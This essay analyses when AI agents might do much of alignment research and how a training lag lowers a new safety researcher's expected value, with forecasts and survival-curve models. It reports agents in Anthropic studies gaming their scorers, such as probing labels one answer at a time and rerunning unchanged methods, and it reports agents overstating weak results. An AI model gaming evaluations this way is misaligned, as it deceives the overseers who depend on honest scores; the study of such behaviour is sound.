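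The models were better at identifying applicants mentors would reject than those they would choose. Mentors almost never ranked someone the AI had advised them to reject, but they ranked only about 3% of those it recommended. The scores also had almost no correlation with results on a work test designed by Anthropic, although only 87 people took it and all had already passed a demanding selection. This fits what Zurek heard from programme staff, who were mostly sceptical of AI screening except for rejecting obvious mismatches. MATS did not measure how many hours the new system saved, and reading applications is in any case a small part of a mentor's work.

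A larger saving would have to come from supervision. If AI feedback cut a mentor's weekly hour with each fellow to half an hour, the mentor could take twice as many fellows. How much time AI could save depends on how they use that hour. An assistant that finds bugs would save little time for a mentor who spends the hour discussing whether the project is worth continuing. The MATS interviews include no example of an organisation that took on more juniors because AI had reduced its senior staff's workload.

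## When might AI systems do much of alignment research?

AI agents can already carry out some alignment research from first idea to final test, if people choose the problem and supply a way to score the answers. An agent is an AI system that works through a long task by itself, writing code, running it and reacting to the results. The best evidence comes from two studies Anthropic published in 2026, in which teams of agents worked on safety problems for days.

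### Agents with a score to improve

The April study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, dealt with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Nobody can yet test this with people supervising a superhuman system, so the study used a small language model in place of the human and a larger one in place of the advanced AI. The small model labels examples, with many mistakes, and the larger model learns from those labels. The score is the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovers, from 0 if it does no better than the small model to 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels. For example, if the small model gets 60% of answers right and the larger model would have got 80% with correct labels, a result of 70% scores 0.5.

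Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on one task, predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Their best score was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same task for five days. Each had its own workspace and a vague suggestion of where to start, and they shared a forum for findings and a server that scored their attempts. They scored 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 for each hour a copy worked.

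The comparison makes the agents look better than they are, partly because they worked 800 hours in total, while two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which let them learn about the test itself. Some worked out correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching whether the score rose. On a maths dataset, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and ignored the teacher. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), says the company detected and disqualified such entries.

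The agents' methods only partly transferred to other problems. The best one scored 0.94 in maths and 0.47 in coding, while the second-best scored 0.75 in maths and made coding performance worse. When the researchers tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method in its summary, but identifies it in the technical report as one that had scored 0.78, so the best method may not have been tried at that scale. Anthropic also warned that the result does not make current models "general-purpose alignment scientists", because it had deliberately picked a problem with a single objective measure of success, which most alignment problems lack.

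*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether agents could train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small language models. These include deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user who is wrong) and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing what the user wants). For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, trying each one for about half an hour on a single chip, and reading each other's results.

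Each failure had three to five public benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated what share of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score a method had closed. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which favours methods that improve every benchmark. With two benchmarks, closing 90% of the gap on one and 10% on the other gives 30%, rather than the 50% an ordinary average would give, and failing to improve one of them gives zero. The rules banned methods that copied a stronger model, used benchmark data, or clearly damaged the trained model's maths, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

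The agents made progress on all ten failures. According to Anthropic, they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. Their top methods also beat the untrained models on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Twenty-eight human researchers each spent up to eight hours devising methods for the same benchmarks. They had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Someone who enters the field in October 2026 will have 2.5 years of experience in spring 2029.

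However, the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, which is most of what empirical researchers do. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with an average of 20% for six human proposals, but the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues read the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

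The August study also found that agents did no better when they started from a human researcher's idea than when they chose their own. In April, agents had made much faster progress when people gave each of them a different starting point. Opus 4.8 may need less guidance than Opus 4.6 did, or the August problems may have needed less of it because people had already published so much about them. The agents relied heavily on that published work. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods were variations on one published technique.

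In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to improve the alignment of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same simulated audits that produced the score. The study did not test whether such gains survive further training on other tasks. It found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in most of those the agent had rerun an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

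### What the companies report about themselves

In late 2025 The Information reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had predicted that AI would do intern-level research by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028. In *Research acceleration* (2026), dated 6 September, OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal "according to our measurements". It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

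The next target is to have, by March 2028, an automated AI researcher that would work under human supervision on both alignment and making AI more capable. At the slow end of the range for fellows, getting a first publishable result takes 17 months, so a person who starts training in October 2026 would have one in March 2028.

Much of OpenAI's evidence measures activity. By mid-August, its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a human in its research organisation. Its figures on success are more useful. Over the previous six months, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, as judged by an AI classifier, had needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning was a minimal share of the agents' output, and OpenAI says people still decide which ideas to pursue and which results to build on.

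Anthropic rates AI's role in its own research on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy, developed by the research organisation Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February 2026. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude leads or collaborates closely with a person on more than 90% of the work. It is not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

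These figures cover all AI research at the company, and safety is a small part of it. In one week in July, safety work took about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development. Its share of the computing power for AI-driven research was about 12%. AI may therefore account for a larger share of safety work than of AI research overall, but the 26% could be far too high or too low for alignment research alone.

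Both companies produced these numbers themselves, from records that outsiders cannot inspect. The companies also have commercial reasons to report fast progress, although the same figures could attract regulation. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to its employees', which would let them check its numbers properly.

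The share of the work AI does is also very different from how much it speeds up the research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) covers the company's August risk report, in which Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast. One would expect this if Claude writes most of the code but coding is only part of the job. If researchers spent 40% of their time on code and AI reduced that to nothing, the research would go only about 1.7 times as fast, because the other 60% would take as long as before.

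Even that estimate is uncertain. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). It cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like Anthropic's. It also objected that Anthropic's argument did not consider that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, agrees that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but thinks the effect is probably too small to have accelerated progress much.

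### What happened without a score

Agents did much worse when they had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had to write a paper good enough for a top conference. It had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original paper then reviewed the agent's paper.

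The agents did all the engineering without human help. Their papers scored 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents understood the questions, and their first hypotheses closely resembled those of the human authors. But they tested the hypotheses on small datasets that they made up or picked by hand, and then presented weak negative results as important findings. They dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. Both agents spent less than half of the money for model use.

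AI reviewers read the agents' drafts dozens of times, never recommended acceptance, and raised many of the problems that the human reviewers found later. The agents responded by adding caveats to the text instead of designing better experiments.

The August study used the same model, so most of the difference probably comes from the task. In that study, half an hour of training and a score were enough to show whether an idea had worked. A NeurIPS author has to know when evidence is too weak to settle the question, which is part of research taste.

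Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. NeurIPS also rejects many papers written by people. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software, nearly all the same failures appeared. They plan to try newer models on more papers, and the results could be quite different.

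The experiment tested independent research, since the agents had no mentor. If a newcomer at a fellowship spent the first day on a made-up dataset, their mentor would point this out at the next weekly meeting. The result is therefore weak evidence that people will keep working as supervised contributors, and better evidence that they will keep working as independent researchers and leads for a while.

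### Which parts of alignment research go first

The forum analysis that predicts most capabilities research will speed up tenfold before safety research does scores five areas of each. Each area gets a score from 1 to 10 on seven factors, including how good the feedback is, how much creativity the work needs and whether computing power or labour is scarcer. A higher score means the area is easier to speed up. Capabilities research averages 6.45 overall and safety research 5.21. The scores combine the author's judgements with those of several AI models.

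Capabilities research scores much higher on feedback, averaging 7.5 against 3.4 for safety research. A researcher who makes training cheaper can see the saving immediately, whereas one who makes a model seem more honest may not know whether it is more honest or better at hiding its lies. But safety research leads by almost as much on computing power, 8.1 to 4.5, because its experiments need less of it and extra labour therefore helps more. The two factors have equal weight, so they nearly cancel out. Most of the remaining difference comes from the creativity that safety research requires, the risk that a misaligned AI would sabotage it, and companies' weaker financial incentive to automate it. The predicted order is still fairly robust, because the weight on computing power would have to more than double to reverse it.

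One commenter disagreed about how long experiments take, arguing that as AI improves, capabilities researchers have to measure performance on tasks that last weeks or months, while safety researchers can still test many questions in minutes or hours. If so, safety research might keep up. But Chen and colleagues expect some of the harder alignment failures to appear only when agents have been working for days, so they think alignment could improve more slowly than capabilities. Both could be right about different failures. For example, testing a jailbreak takes minutes, but observing whether an agent drifts from its instructions over a week takes a week.

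Among the safety areas, tests for dangerous capabilities (5.93) and control (5.78) rank as the easiest to speed up, followed by interpretability (5.53), scalable oversight (4.76) and alignment theory (4.04). Yet the April study automated a problem from scalable oversight, the second-hardest area on the list, by turning it into a number that agents could improve. How early a project can be automated may depend less on its field than on whether someone can build a good measure for it.

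Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, sorts research by the kind of work instead of by field. David Africa works at the UK AI Security Institute and is also one of Kirgis's co-authors, so his notes and that study are not fully independent. He distinguishes four kinds of work:

| Kind of work | Example | Africa's expectation in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a precise specification | Running a set of tests on a new model | Nearly full automation within 6 to 12 months |
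| Open-ended technical work within one field | Designing a new test for sycophancy | Steady progress, slower in theory than in experiments |
| Turning a vague worry into a precise question | Defining "deceptive alignment" well enough to test for it | Perhaps twice as fast with AI help, but no step change within 18 months |
| Strategic judgement | Deciding what the field should work on | Last to go |

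The first kind is execution work, and Africa advised against hiring or funding people mainly to do it. He forecast that it would be nearly fully automated sometime between September 2026 and March 2027. The agents' engineering in the NeurIPS experiment fits that forecast, but humans intervened frequently at OpenAI, which suggests that September 2026 was too optimistic. The two Anthropic studies are mostly the second kind of work, with people supplying the precise question.

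Africa thinks that most of the research agendas he considered are stuck on the third kind of work. An AI can suggest twenty ways to define a worry, but a person still has to judge which one captures what matters. He admits that there is little quantitative evidence about how well AI does this, and that his evidence on strategic judgement is mostly an absence of claims that AI can do it. A better way to check claims about alignment could suddenly make this work automatable. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that without such a method, automated research could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor agents notice.

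### What the forecasts actually predict

One way to estimate when this might happen is to extrapolate METR's time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Africa started from about 14.5 hours in March 2026, although a colleague thought that was too high. If the horizon doubles every 129 days, it will reach roughly 115 hours, or nearly three working weeks, at the start of April 2027. If it doubles every 210 days, as it did over the longer run, it will be about 50 hours. Anthropic likewise projects that, if the trend holds, AI could in 2027 handle tasks that take a person weeks.

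METR measures these horizons on software and research-engineering tasks. An agent could have a three-week horizon on such tasks and still fail at a three-week research project, because research also requires noticing when a project is not making progress. The extrapolation is a reasonable guide to when AI will take over execution work, but a poor guide to when AI will replace a research lead.

None of the well-known forecasts has substantial automation of alignment research as its event:

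| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI makes progress in algorithms ten times as fast | December 2031 |
| Forecasting Research Institute and METR | AI research and development goes three times as fast by 2029 | 20% according to experts in the field, 8% according to superforecasters |
| Metaculus | Artificial general intelligence | About five years away, as Ord reported in March 2026 |
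| Kokotajlo | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median of 2030, as Ord reported in March 2026 |

Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the first and last rows are not independent opinions. Superforecasters are people with an excellent record of predicting events in general, but they usually know less about AI than the experts.

The forecasts about speed could come true while people still do most alignment research. For example, AI might triple the pace of AI research by making training more efficient, without getting any better at telling whether a model is honest. AI could also take over nearly all the execution work in alignment while research as a whole moves less than twice as fast as before, and Anthropic's reports suggest that something like this has begun.

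AI systems could probably do much of alignment research before they reach general intelligence. An AI that matches top experts at virtually everything could also do alignment research, and earlier systems would almost certainly have automated the execution work. But companies might not trust such an AI with alignment, in which case people would keep doing the research after it arrived. Forethought, a research organisation, gives about a 60% chance that full automation of AI research would then compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. Anyone still in training when that happened would have very little calendar time to finish.

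### Three illustrative timelines

Nobody has forecast when AI systems will do much of alignment research, so the three made-up distributions below illustrate the effect of a training lag. Their medians are 2, 5 and 15 years from October 2026, which is October 2028, 2031 and 2041.

All three assume that the chance of substantial automation is the same every year if it has not happened yet. If the median is m years, the probability that it has still not happened after t years is:

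S(t) = 0.5^(t/m)

With a median of 5 years, for instance, the probability is 50% after 5 years and 25% after 10. The table gives points on the three survival curves:

| Years from October 2026 | Median of 2 years | Median of 5 years | Median of 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 87% | 95% |
| 2 | 50% | 76% | 91% |
| 3 | 35% | 66% | 87% |
| 5 | 18% | 50% | 79% |
| 10 | 3% | 25% | 63% |

The shortest curve fits someone who expects OpenAI to reach its March 2028 target about half a year late and to use the result for alignment. The middle curve roughly matches the dates from Metaculus and the AI Futures Project, if substantial automation coincides with the events they forecast. The longest curve gives a 21% chance of automation within five years, close to Ord's one-in-five chance of transformative AI over that period.

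Assuming a constant yearly chance of automation simplifies the arithmetic but probably overstates the chance in the next few months. The shortest curve gives a 29% chance of substantial automation by October 2027. That is plausible for the work of supervised contributors, but for the work of research leads it is hard to reconcile with the NeurIPS experiment. The same person could reasonably use the two-year curve for carrying out research and the fifteen-year curve for choosing what to study.

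## How does the training lag change the expected value of a new recruit?

With a median of four years until substantial automation, a recruit who needs three years of training can expect to do 59% as much research as someone who could start at full strength today. With a median of two years, the figure is 35%. The simple model behind these figures leaves out some important factors. Trainees do useful work before they finish, so the delay reduces their output by less than the figures indicate. But research may be worth more now than later, which would make the delay more harmful.

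### From the survival curve to a number

A recruit's expected value is a sum over future dates. For each date t, multiply three quantities:

- S(t), the survival curve.
- q(t), the recruit's output, where 1 is the output of a fully trained researcher.
- w(t), the worth of a unit of research done at that date.

Then add up the results:

V = Σ S(t) × q(t) × w(t)

In the simplest case, the chance of automation is the same every year, the recruit produces nothing during training and works at full output afterwards, and research is worth the same at every date until automation makes it worthless.

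If the median time to automation is four years, the chance that the research has not yet been automated is 92% in the middle of the first year, 77% in the middle of the second and 65% in the middle of the third. Someone who could start today would therefore do an expected 0.92 + 0.77 + 0.65 = 2.34 years of research in the first three years. Adding all later years brings the total to 5.77. A recruit who spends the first three years training loses the 2.34 years and keeps 3.43, which is 59% of the total.

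For a lag of L years and a median of M years, the same sum gives

share kept = 2^(−L/M)

Without a lag, the total is the whole area under the survival curve, M/ln 2, or about 1.44 times the median. A lag removes the area to the left of L, leaving 2^(−L/M) of the original.

To break even under the same formula, two extra years of training must make someone 1.4 times as productive if the median is four years, and twice as productive if it is two years.

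The amounts can be small, which is easy to miss when they are expressed as a share. With a median of two years until automation and a training lag of three years, a recruit can expect 1.9 years of training and one year of research. The expected training is shorter than three years because automation may arrive before the training ends.

The table compares this case with one in which everybody knows the date of automation in advance:

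| Training lag | Median of 4 years | Known date in 4 years | Median of 2 years | Known date in 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 93% | 90% | 87% | 79% |
| 1 year | 84% | 75% | 71% | 50% |
| 3 years | 59% | 25% | 35% | 0% |
| 5 years | 42% | 0% | 18% | 0% |

Training takes at least about five months for a supervised contributor and usually five years for a research lead. AI will probably take over execution work first, so the two roles need different median times to automation. With a median of four years, a supervised contributor who trains for 17 months keeps 78% of the expected value they would have with no lag. With a median of fifteen years, a future lead who trains for five years keeps 79%, about the same share despite the much longer training.

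### Why the spread matters as much as the median

If automation is certain to arrive in four years, a recruit who trains for three can work for one, or 25% of the time available. If automation instead has a constant chance of arriving each year, with a median of four years, the recruit keeps 59% of the expected working time. The share is higher because automation might take much longer than four years, which would give the recruit a long time to use the training.

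A distribution between these two extremes gives a result between them. If automation is equally likely at any moment in the next eight years, the median is still four years, and a recruit with a three-year lag keeps 39%.

The chance of finishing in time is therefore a poor guide to the share of value kept. If automation is known to be four years away, the recruit is certain to finish in time but loses three-quarters of the value. The two figures are equal when the yearly chance of automation is constant, because someone who finishes training before automation can then expect as many working years ahead as an already trained person could at the start. The share kept is lower than the chance of finishing in time if the yearly chance of automation rises over time, and higher if it falls.

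Forecasts often have longer tails than the simple model. Ord reports that Kokotajlo has a median of 2030 but gives a 10% chance of a date after 2050. The simple model, with a constant yearly chance and a median of four years, gives less than 2% for dates that late. On a forecast like Kokotajlo's, the recruit would keep more than 59% of their expected value, provided that research done in the 2040s is worth as much as research done now.

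That condition matters a lot even in the simple model. With a median of four years and a lag of three, 78% of the recruit's expected work comes from cases where automation takes more than eight years, which have a one-in-four chance of happening. The 59% does not hold if an extra researcher matters much less in such a slow scenario.

### Relaxing the assumptions

The next table keeps the three-year lag and changes one assumption at a time.

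| Assumption changed | Median of 4 years | Median of 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 35% |
| Output rises steadily from zero to full during training | 78% | 62% |
| No output during training, and mentoring costs a tenth of a trained researcher's output | 55% | 29% |
| Research after automation keeps a tenth of its value, over a 20-year career | 66% | 57% |

**Output during training** makes the largest difference. Few trainees improve as smoothly as the table assumes, but someone who does supervised projects from the third month is closer to that pattern than to producing nothing for three years. The gain from counting this output is largest when the median is short, because the early years then make up more of the total.

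**Mentoring** takes little time per person. An hour a week is 2.5% of a 40-hour week, and if a senior researcher's hour is worth four of an ordinary researcher's, that equals a tenth of an ordinary researcher's week, the figure in the table. But the mentor spends this time at the start, when automation probably hasn't happened, and gets the benefit later, when it may have. The loss is also greater if the mentor could have spent the same hour on somebody closer to being productive.

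**Gradual automation** does not necessarily change the answer. If a researcher's work is certain to lose half its value every four years, a three-year lag leaves 59% of the expected value, as before. The result changes when AI takes over some parts of the job much earlier than others. Suppose that half of a trained researcher's output is execution work, with a median of two years until automation, and half is choosing and judging research, with a median of fifteen. A recruit who can do both after three years keeps 81%, because most of the expected value comes from choosing and judging research, which is likely to be automated later. If learning to choose and judge research takes five years instead, the share is 74%.

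**Value after automation** raises the share because a recruit who arrives late can still do useful work. A tenth may be too low if human judgement becomes scarce while AI does the experiments, and would be too high if automated research goes wrong and a catastrophe follows.

None of these changes affects w(t), the value of research at different dates before automation. That value was a central point of disagreement in a 2023 exchange about whether AI timelines should affect the decision to do a PhD.

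### The 2023 exchange about PhDs

In *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (2023), Alex Lawsen, then a careers adviser at 80,000 Hours, used a Metaculus forecast with a median date for AGI of July 2027. The forecast gave a 41% chance that AGI would arrive after January 2029, then six years away, and a 9% chance to the odd possibility that AGI already existed. Excluding that 9% leaves 41 out of 91, or 45%, as the share of a career's value that would remain after a six-year delay. A PhD would be worth the delay if it made the person slightly more than twice as effective.

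The 45% is the chance of finishing training before AGI arrives. If the yearly chance of AGI was constant, it is also the share of a recruit's value kept despite the lag. The formula gives a similar figure of 40% for a six-year lag and a median of four and a half years until AGI. Metaculus gave an 11% chance that AGI would not arrive before 2050, which is a longer tail than the formula assumes.

Lawsen did not think people should take the 45% literally. He considered Metaculus unreliable on a question this hard and thought the extra uncertainty should flatten the distribution. Flattening it adds probability to late dates, which favours a PhD, but he acknowledged that it can also add some to very early dates.

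He also thought it badly wrong to treat a PhD as six years of lost work. It is more like an entry-level research job, although the first year or two of an American PhD is often mostly classes. One of his examples was Collin Burns, who published a notable paper in the second year of a PhD. If a student's research is worth half as much per year as a graduate's, the 45% becomes about 73%.

People who skip the PhD often end up on a different career path, which may be much better or much worse for reasons unrelated to AI. Lawsen concluded that how well a particular PhD suits a particular person matters more than when AGI arrives.

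A commenter objected that this did not support the post's title. The commenter argued that shorter timelines should at least mean a PhD has to suit someone better to be worth starting, and that fewer people should start one. Lawsen replied that timelines change the value of the options only a little, while personal fit can change it a lot.

A change in timelines affects a recruit's expected value more when timelines are already short. A six-year delay with no output keeps 85% of the value if the median timeline is 25 years, 81% if it is 20, 66% if it is ten, and 44% if it is five. If the median is two years, only 12.5% is left, so a PhD would need to make the student eight times as productive to break even.

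Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, made a similar point in the comments. He agreed that moving the median from 25 years to 20 would hardly matter, but thought the decision could depend heavily on the probability that AI arrives within ten years. He also agreed that PhD students do useful research. His main objection was that Lawsen had treated all work before AGI as equally valuable, regardless of when it was done.

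Todd estimated that the AI safety community was growing by at least 40% a year and that, if timelines were short, it would probably still be growing by 10–20% a year or more when the danger arrived. Community-building work compounds, so doing it a year earlier would make it 10–20% more valuable. He concluded that a year of labour now could be worth three to ten times as much as a year of labour ten years later. Growth of 10–20% a year compounds to only 2.6 to 6.2 times over a decade, so the top of his range requires faster growth for part of the decade.

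For direct research, Todd relied on serial dependence, meaning some steps can't begin until others are finished. As a result, a hundred people working for one year will achieve far less than ten people working for ten years. A researcher who starts late may therefore miss the chance to do work that later results would have depended on.

Suppose each year of delay divides the value of research by 1.2. The recruit with a three-year lag and a four-year median time to automation then keeps 34% of the value they would have without the lag, instead of 59%. Shortening the median from four years to two, without this discount, would lower the value by about as much.

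Lawsen accepted that community growth belonged in the model but said he had also left out factors that point the other way:

- Work after AGI is probably worth something, especially if AGI means only what the Metaculus question required.
- A PhD removes the most junior years of a career, whereas Todd's argument fits a case in which every year of work simply happens later.
- People who work just before AGI will have a much better picture of what it looks like.
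- Research leads may become more valuable as the field grows, if most of the new people are juniors who need direction.

Todd agreed that work could become more valuable closer to the date. Neither of them estimated how the two effects compare, but a rough comparison is possible. If early research is worth a tenth as much as later research, as Ord thought plausible in 2014, and the danger is 25 to 35 years away, the value of research grows by 7–10% a year. If Todd's effect is 15% a year and the growth from better information is 8%, the growth offsets about half of Todd's effect, and the recruit keeps 49% of their value.

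That is about ten percentage points below the original answer, so Todd's objection weakens the case for long training but doesn't defeat it. But the inputs are guesses, and information may improve much faster in the last few years than Ord's average suggests.

The exchange also covered what happens when people change their minds about timelines. Leaving a PhD is easier than entering one, so a student whose timelines shorten can leave and take a job. But if they shorten only because AGI has arrived, it is too late to switch. Someone who plans for short timelines and turns out to be wrong will still have time to start longer training. Lawsen wasn't sure which consideration mattered more.

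### Choosing a plan across several scenarios

Todd gave another argument for acting as though timelines were shorter than they are. If people can achieve more in short-timeline scenarios, they should give those scenarios more attention than their probability alone would justify. Someone who assigns a one-third probability each to AGI arriving within ten years, in the medium term and in the long term might want the community to divide its effort 70%, 15% and 15%.

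Ryan Kidd reached a different conclusion for people new to research. He had noticed newcomers adopting short timelines and immediately abandoning everything else for projects that might produce results soon, although many lacked the experience to contribute much. *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* suggests that they write down the probability of AGI in 2027, 2032 and 2042, the plan they would follow if they were certain of each date, and how much each plan would reduce the risk of catastrophe. They would then multiply each plan's risk reduction by the probability of its date and pursue the plan with the highest result, known in mathematics as the "argmax".

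Read literally, the rule counts each plan only in the scenario for which the person designed it. The made-up example below uses probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30% for substantial automation in 2028, 2032 and 2042:

| Plan | Impact if 2028 | Impact if 2032 | Impact if 2042 | Kidd's rule, read literally | Expected impact over all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start supervised work now | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0.6 | 4.0 |
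| Train for two years | 0 | 7 | 11 | 2.8 | 6.1 |
| Train for five years | 0 | 2 | 15 | 4.5 | 5.3 |

Following the rule literally means training for five years, but training for two has the highest expected impact because it does reasonably well in both later scenarios. Kidd suggested blending plans, particularly for risk-averse people, but in this example the compromise is best even for someone who doesn't mind risk.

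He wrote the post in half an hour, after a few hours of thought, and expected people to revise their plans often. He warned them not to adjust their probabilities to justify the plan they already preferred. They should also ask what would happen if everybody followed the rule.

Some commenters thought newcomers would use bad estimates. One said that people overestimate how long they need to train, since a few had made useful contributions within their first year, although they generally had a background in AI. The same commenter thought that being one of 300 researchers was more useful than being one of 1,500. Another pointed out that aspiring researchers often say they would have no impact if timelines were short, without considering non-research work such as governance or outreach.

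A subtler objection was that the plan affects how much a person learns about their own prospects. Someone who spends three months on a research project finds out whether they are good at research, and can then use better estimates to choose a longer training. Planning as if each date were certain ignores the value of this learning, because a person who is certain of the date has no use for evidence about it.

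### Do early scenarios deserve extra weight?

The argument for giving early scenarios extra weight predates the current forecasts. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) compared safety work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving in 20 to 70 years. He assumed that, because nobody knew how hard the problem was, each doubling of total effort would add about the same chance of solving it. Under that assumption, an extra researcher's value is inversely proportional to the total work the field will do before AI arrives. If AI arrives late, that total will be much larger, so one researcher will add less.

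His comparison multiplied three ratios: how likely the early scenario was relative to the later one, how much better targeted present work would be for the early scenario, and how much more total work the later problem would receive. The median estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, extra work on early scenarios was about three times as valuable, even though they were less than a quarter as likely.

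A second model, which assumed that work today mainly attracts more people, who attract others in turn, gave the opposite result, with the later scenario 1.5 times as valuable as the early one. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models, and replacing one colleague's estimates with another's could reverse the conclusion.

The benefit of training a recruit comes late, as it does with community growth, but the recruit then does direct research, so neither model fits exactly. In the first model, a recruit who finishes training after the deadline contributes nothing in the early scenario, however valuable an extra researcher would have been.

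Ord argued in 2014 that education should come early because the sooner people learn a skill, the longer they can use it. Three years of training leave 22 years of work if automation is 25 years away, but only one if it is four years away. Ord also thought that some research needs an early start because its steps have to happen in sequence, like building the floors of a skyscraper, but he was least certain about this factor. His examples from business suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most.

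Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, gives much more weight to the order in which research is done. In *"Endgame Safety" for AGI*, he considers moving resources from present research to the last stage before AGI, when researchers will know far more about the systems they must make safe. Byrnes accepts that some work has to wait until then, but thinks there will be too little time for much of the rest. Researchers will be under pressure to finish before somebody less careful deploys a similar system. Conceptual research may take years however many people work on it, and convincing the rest of the field may take years more.

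Hiring can't make up the difference either, because an organisation that suddenly wants ten times as many safety researchers has to take people with less relevant knowledge, who need time-consuming training. Byrnes therefore thinks that research and teaching now will make the final stage easier, because more people will already know the subject when that stage begins. In the formula, w(t) may be very high just before automation, but only people whose q(t) has already risen can benefit from it. This view increases both the value of finishing training early enough and the loss from finishing slightly too late.

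A commenter on the post was less sure that the earlier years of human research matter so much. If AI systems do a large part of all alignment research in the final years before AGI, the result may depend more on what fraction of those systems AI companies assign to alignment. That would make human research less valuable, whether the researcher trained for one year or five.

The most recent comparison of scenarios, Forethought's rough research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026), covers full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. "Leverage" is the expected impact of someone's effort if a given scenario happens, regardless of how likely that scenario is.

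Forethought argues that reducing the risk of an AI takeover is worth more if the world that avoids it is likely to go well. Its two forecasters estimated that the future would be 29% and 54% more valuable with automation in 2035 than in 2027, mainly because a very fast transition would make extreme concentration of power more likely. A person's work on takeover risk is therefore worth more in the 2027 scenario only if it reduces the risk by about 30–50% more than it would in the 2035 scenario. The forecasters said they could easily have ranked the scenarios the other way on a different day.

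Forethought concludes that work to prevent AI takeover has the highest leverage if automation is two to ten years away. Direct work does best towards the shorter end of that range and funding towards the longer end, because large sums are hard to spend well when there is little time to start projects or train researchers.

The conclusion about direct work applies to experienced people who can start immediately. A recruit who starts training in October 2026 with a one-year lag would have three months of productive work before the end of 2027, compared with more than eight years before the end of 2035. To achieve as much in the 2027 scenario as in the 2035 one, the recruit would have to reduce the risk 33 times as much per month of work, or more than 40 times as much after adjusting for Forethought's difference in the value of the future. The adjusted figure for someone already trained is about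 ten.

Ten times is plausible if the field keeps growing quickly. In Cotton-Barratt's first model, an extra month of work counts for about six times as much in the 2027 scenario if the field grows by 25% a year until 2035, and about 15 times as much if it grows by 40%. Forty times is well above both figures. An experienced researcher can therefore reasonably concentrate on 2027, but a newcomer with a one-year lag would usually do better to prepare for a later date. A newcomer with a three-year lag has no productive time in the 2027 scenario. Forethought similarly considers outreach to school and college students much less valuable if automation comes in 2027 than in 2035 or 2045.

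Ord's current view allows for this difference between people. In the July interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he said that the chance of AI arriving first might cut the expected value of a five-year project by a fifth or even by half, but that the project would still be the better choice if its impact was otherwise 10 or 100 times greater. Founding a research field might have that much more impact, but ordinary research training may not, and Ord did not claim that it does.

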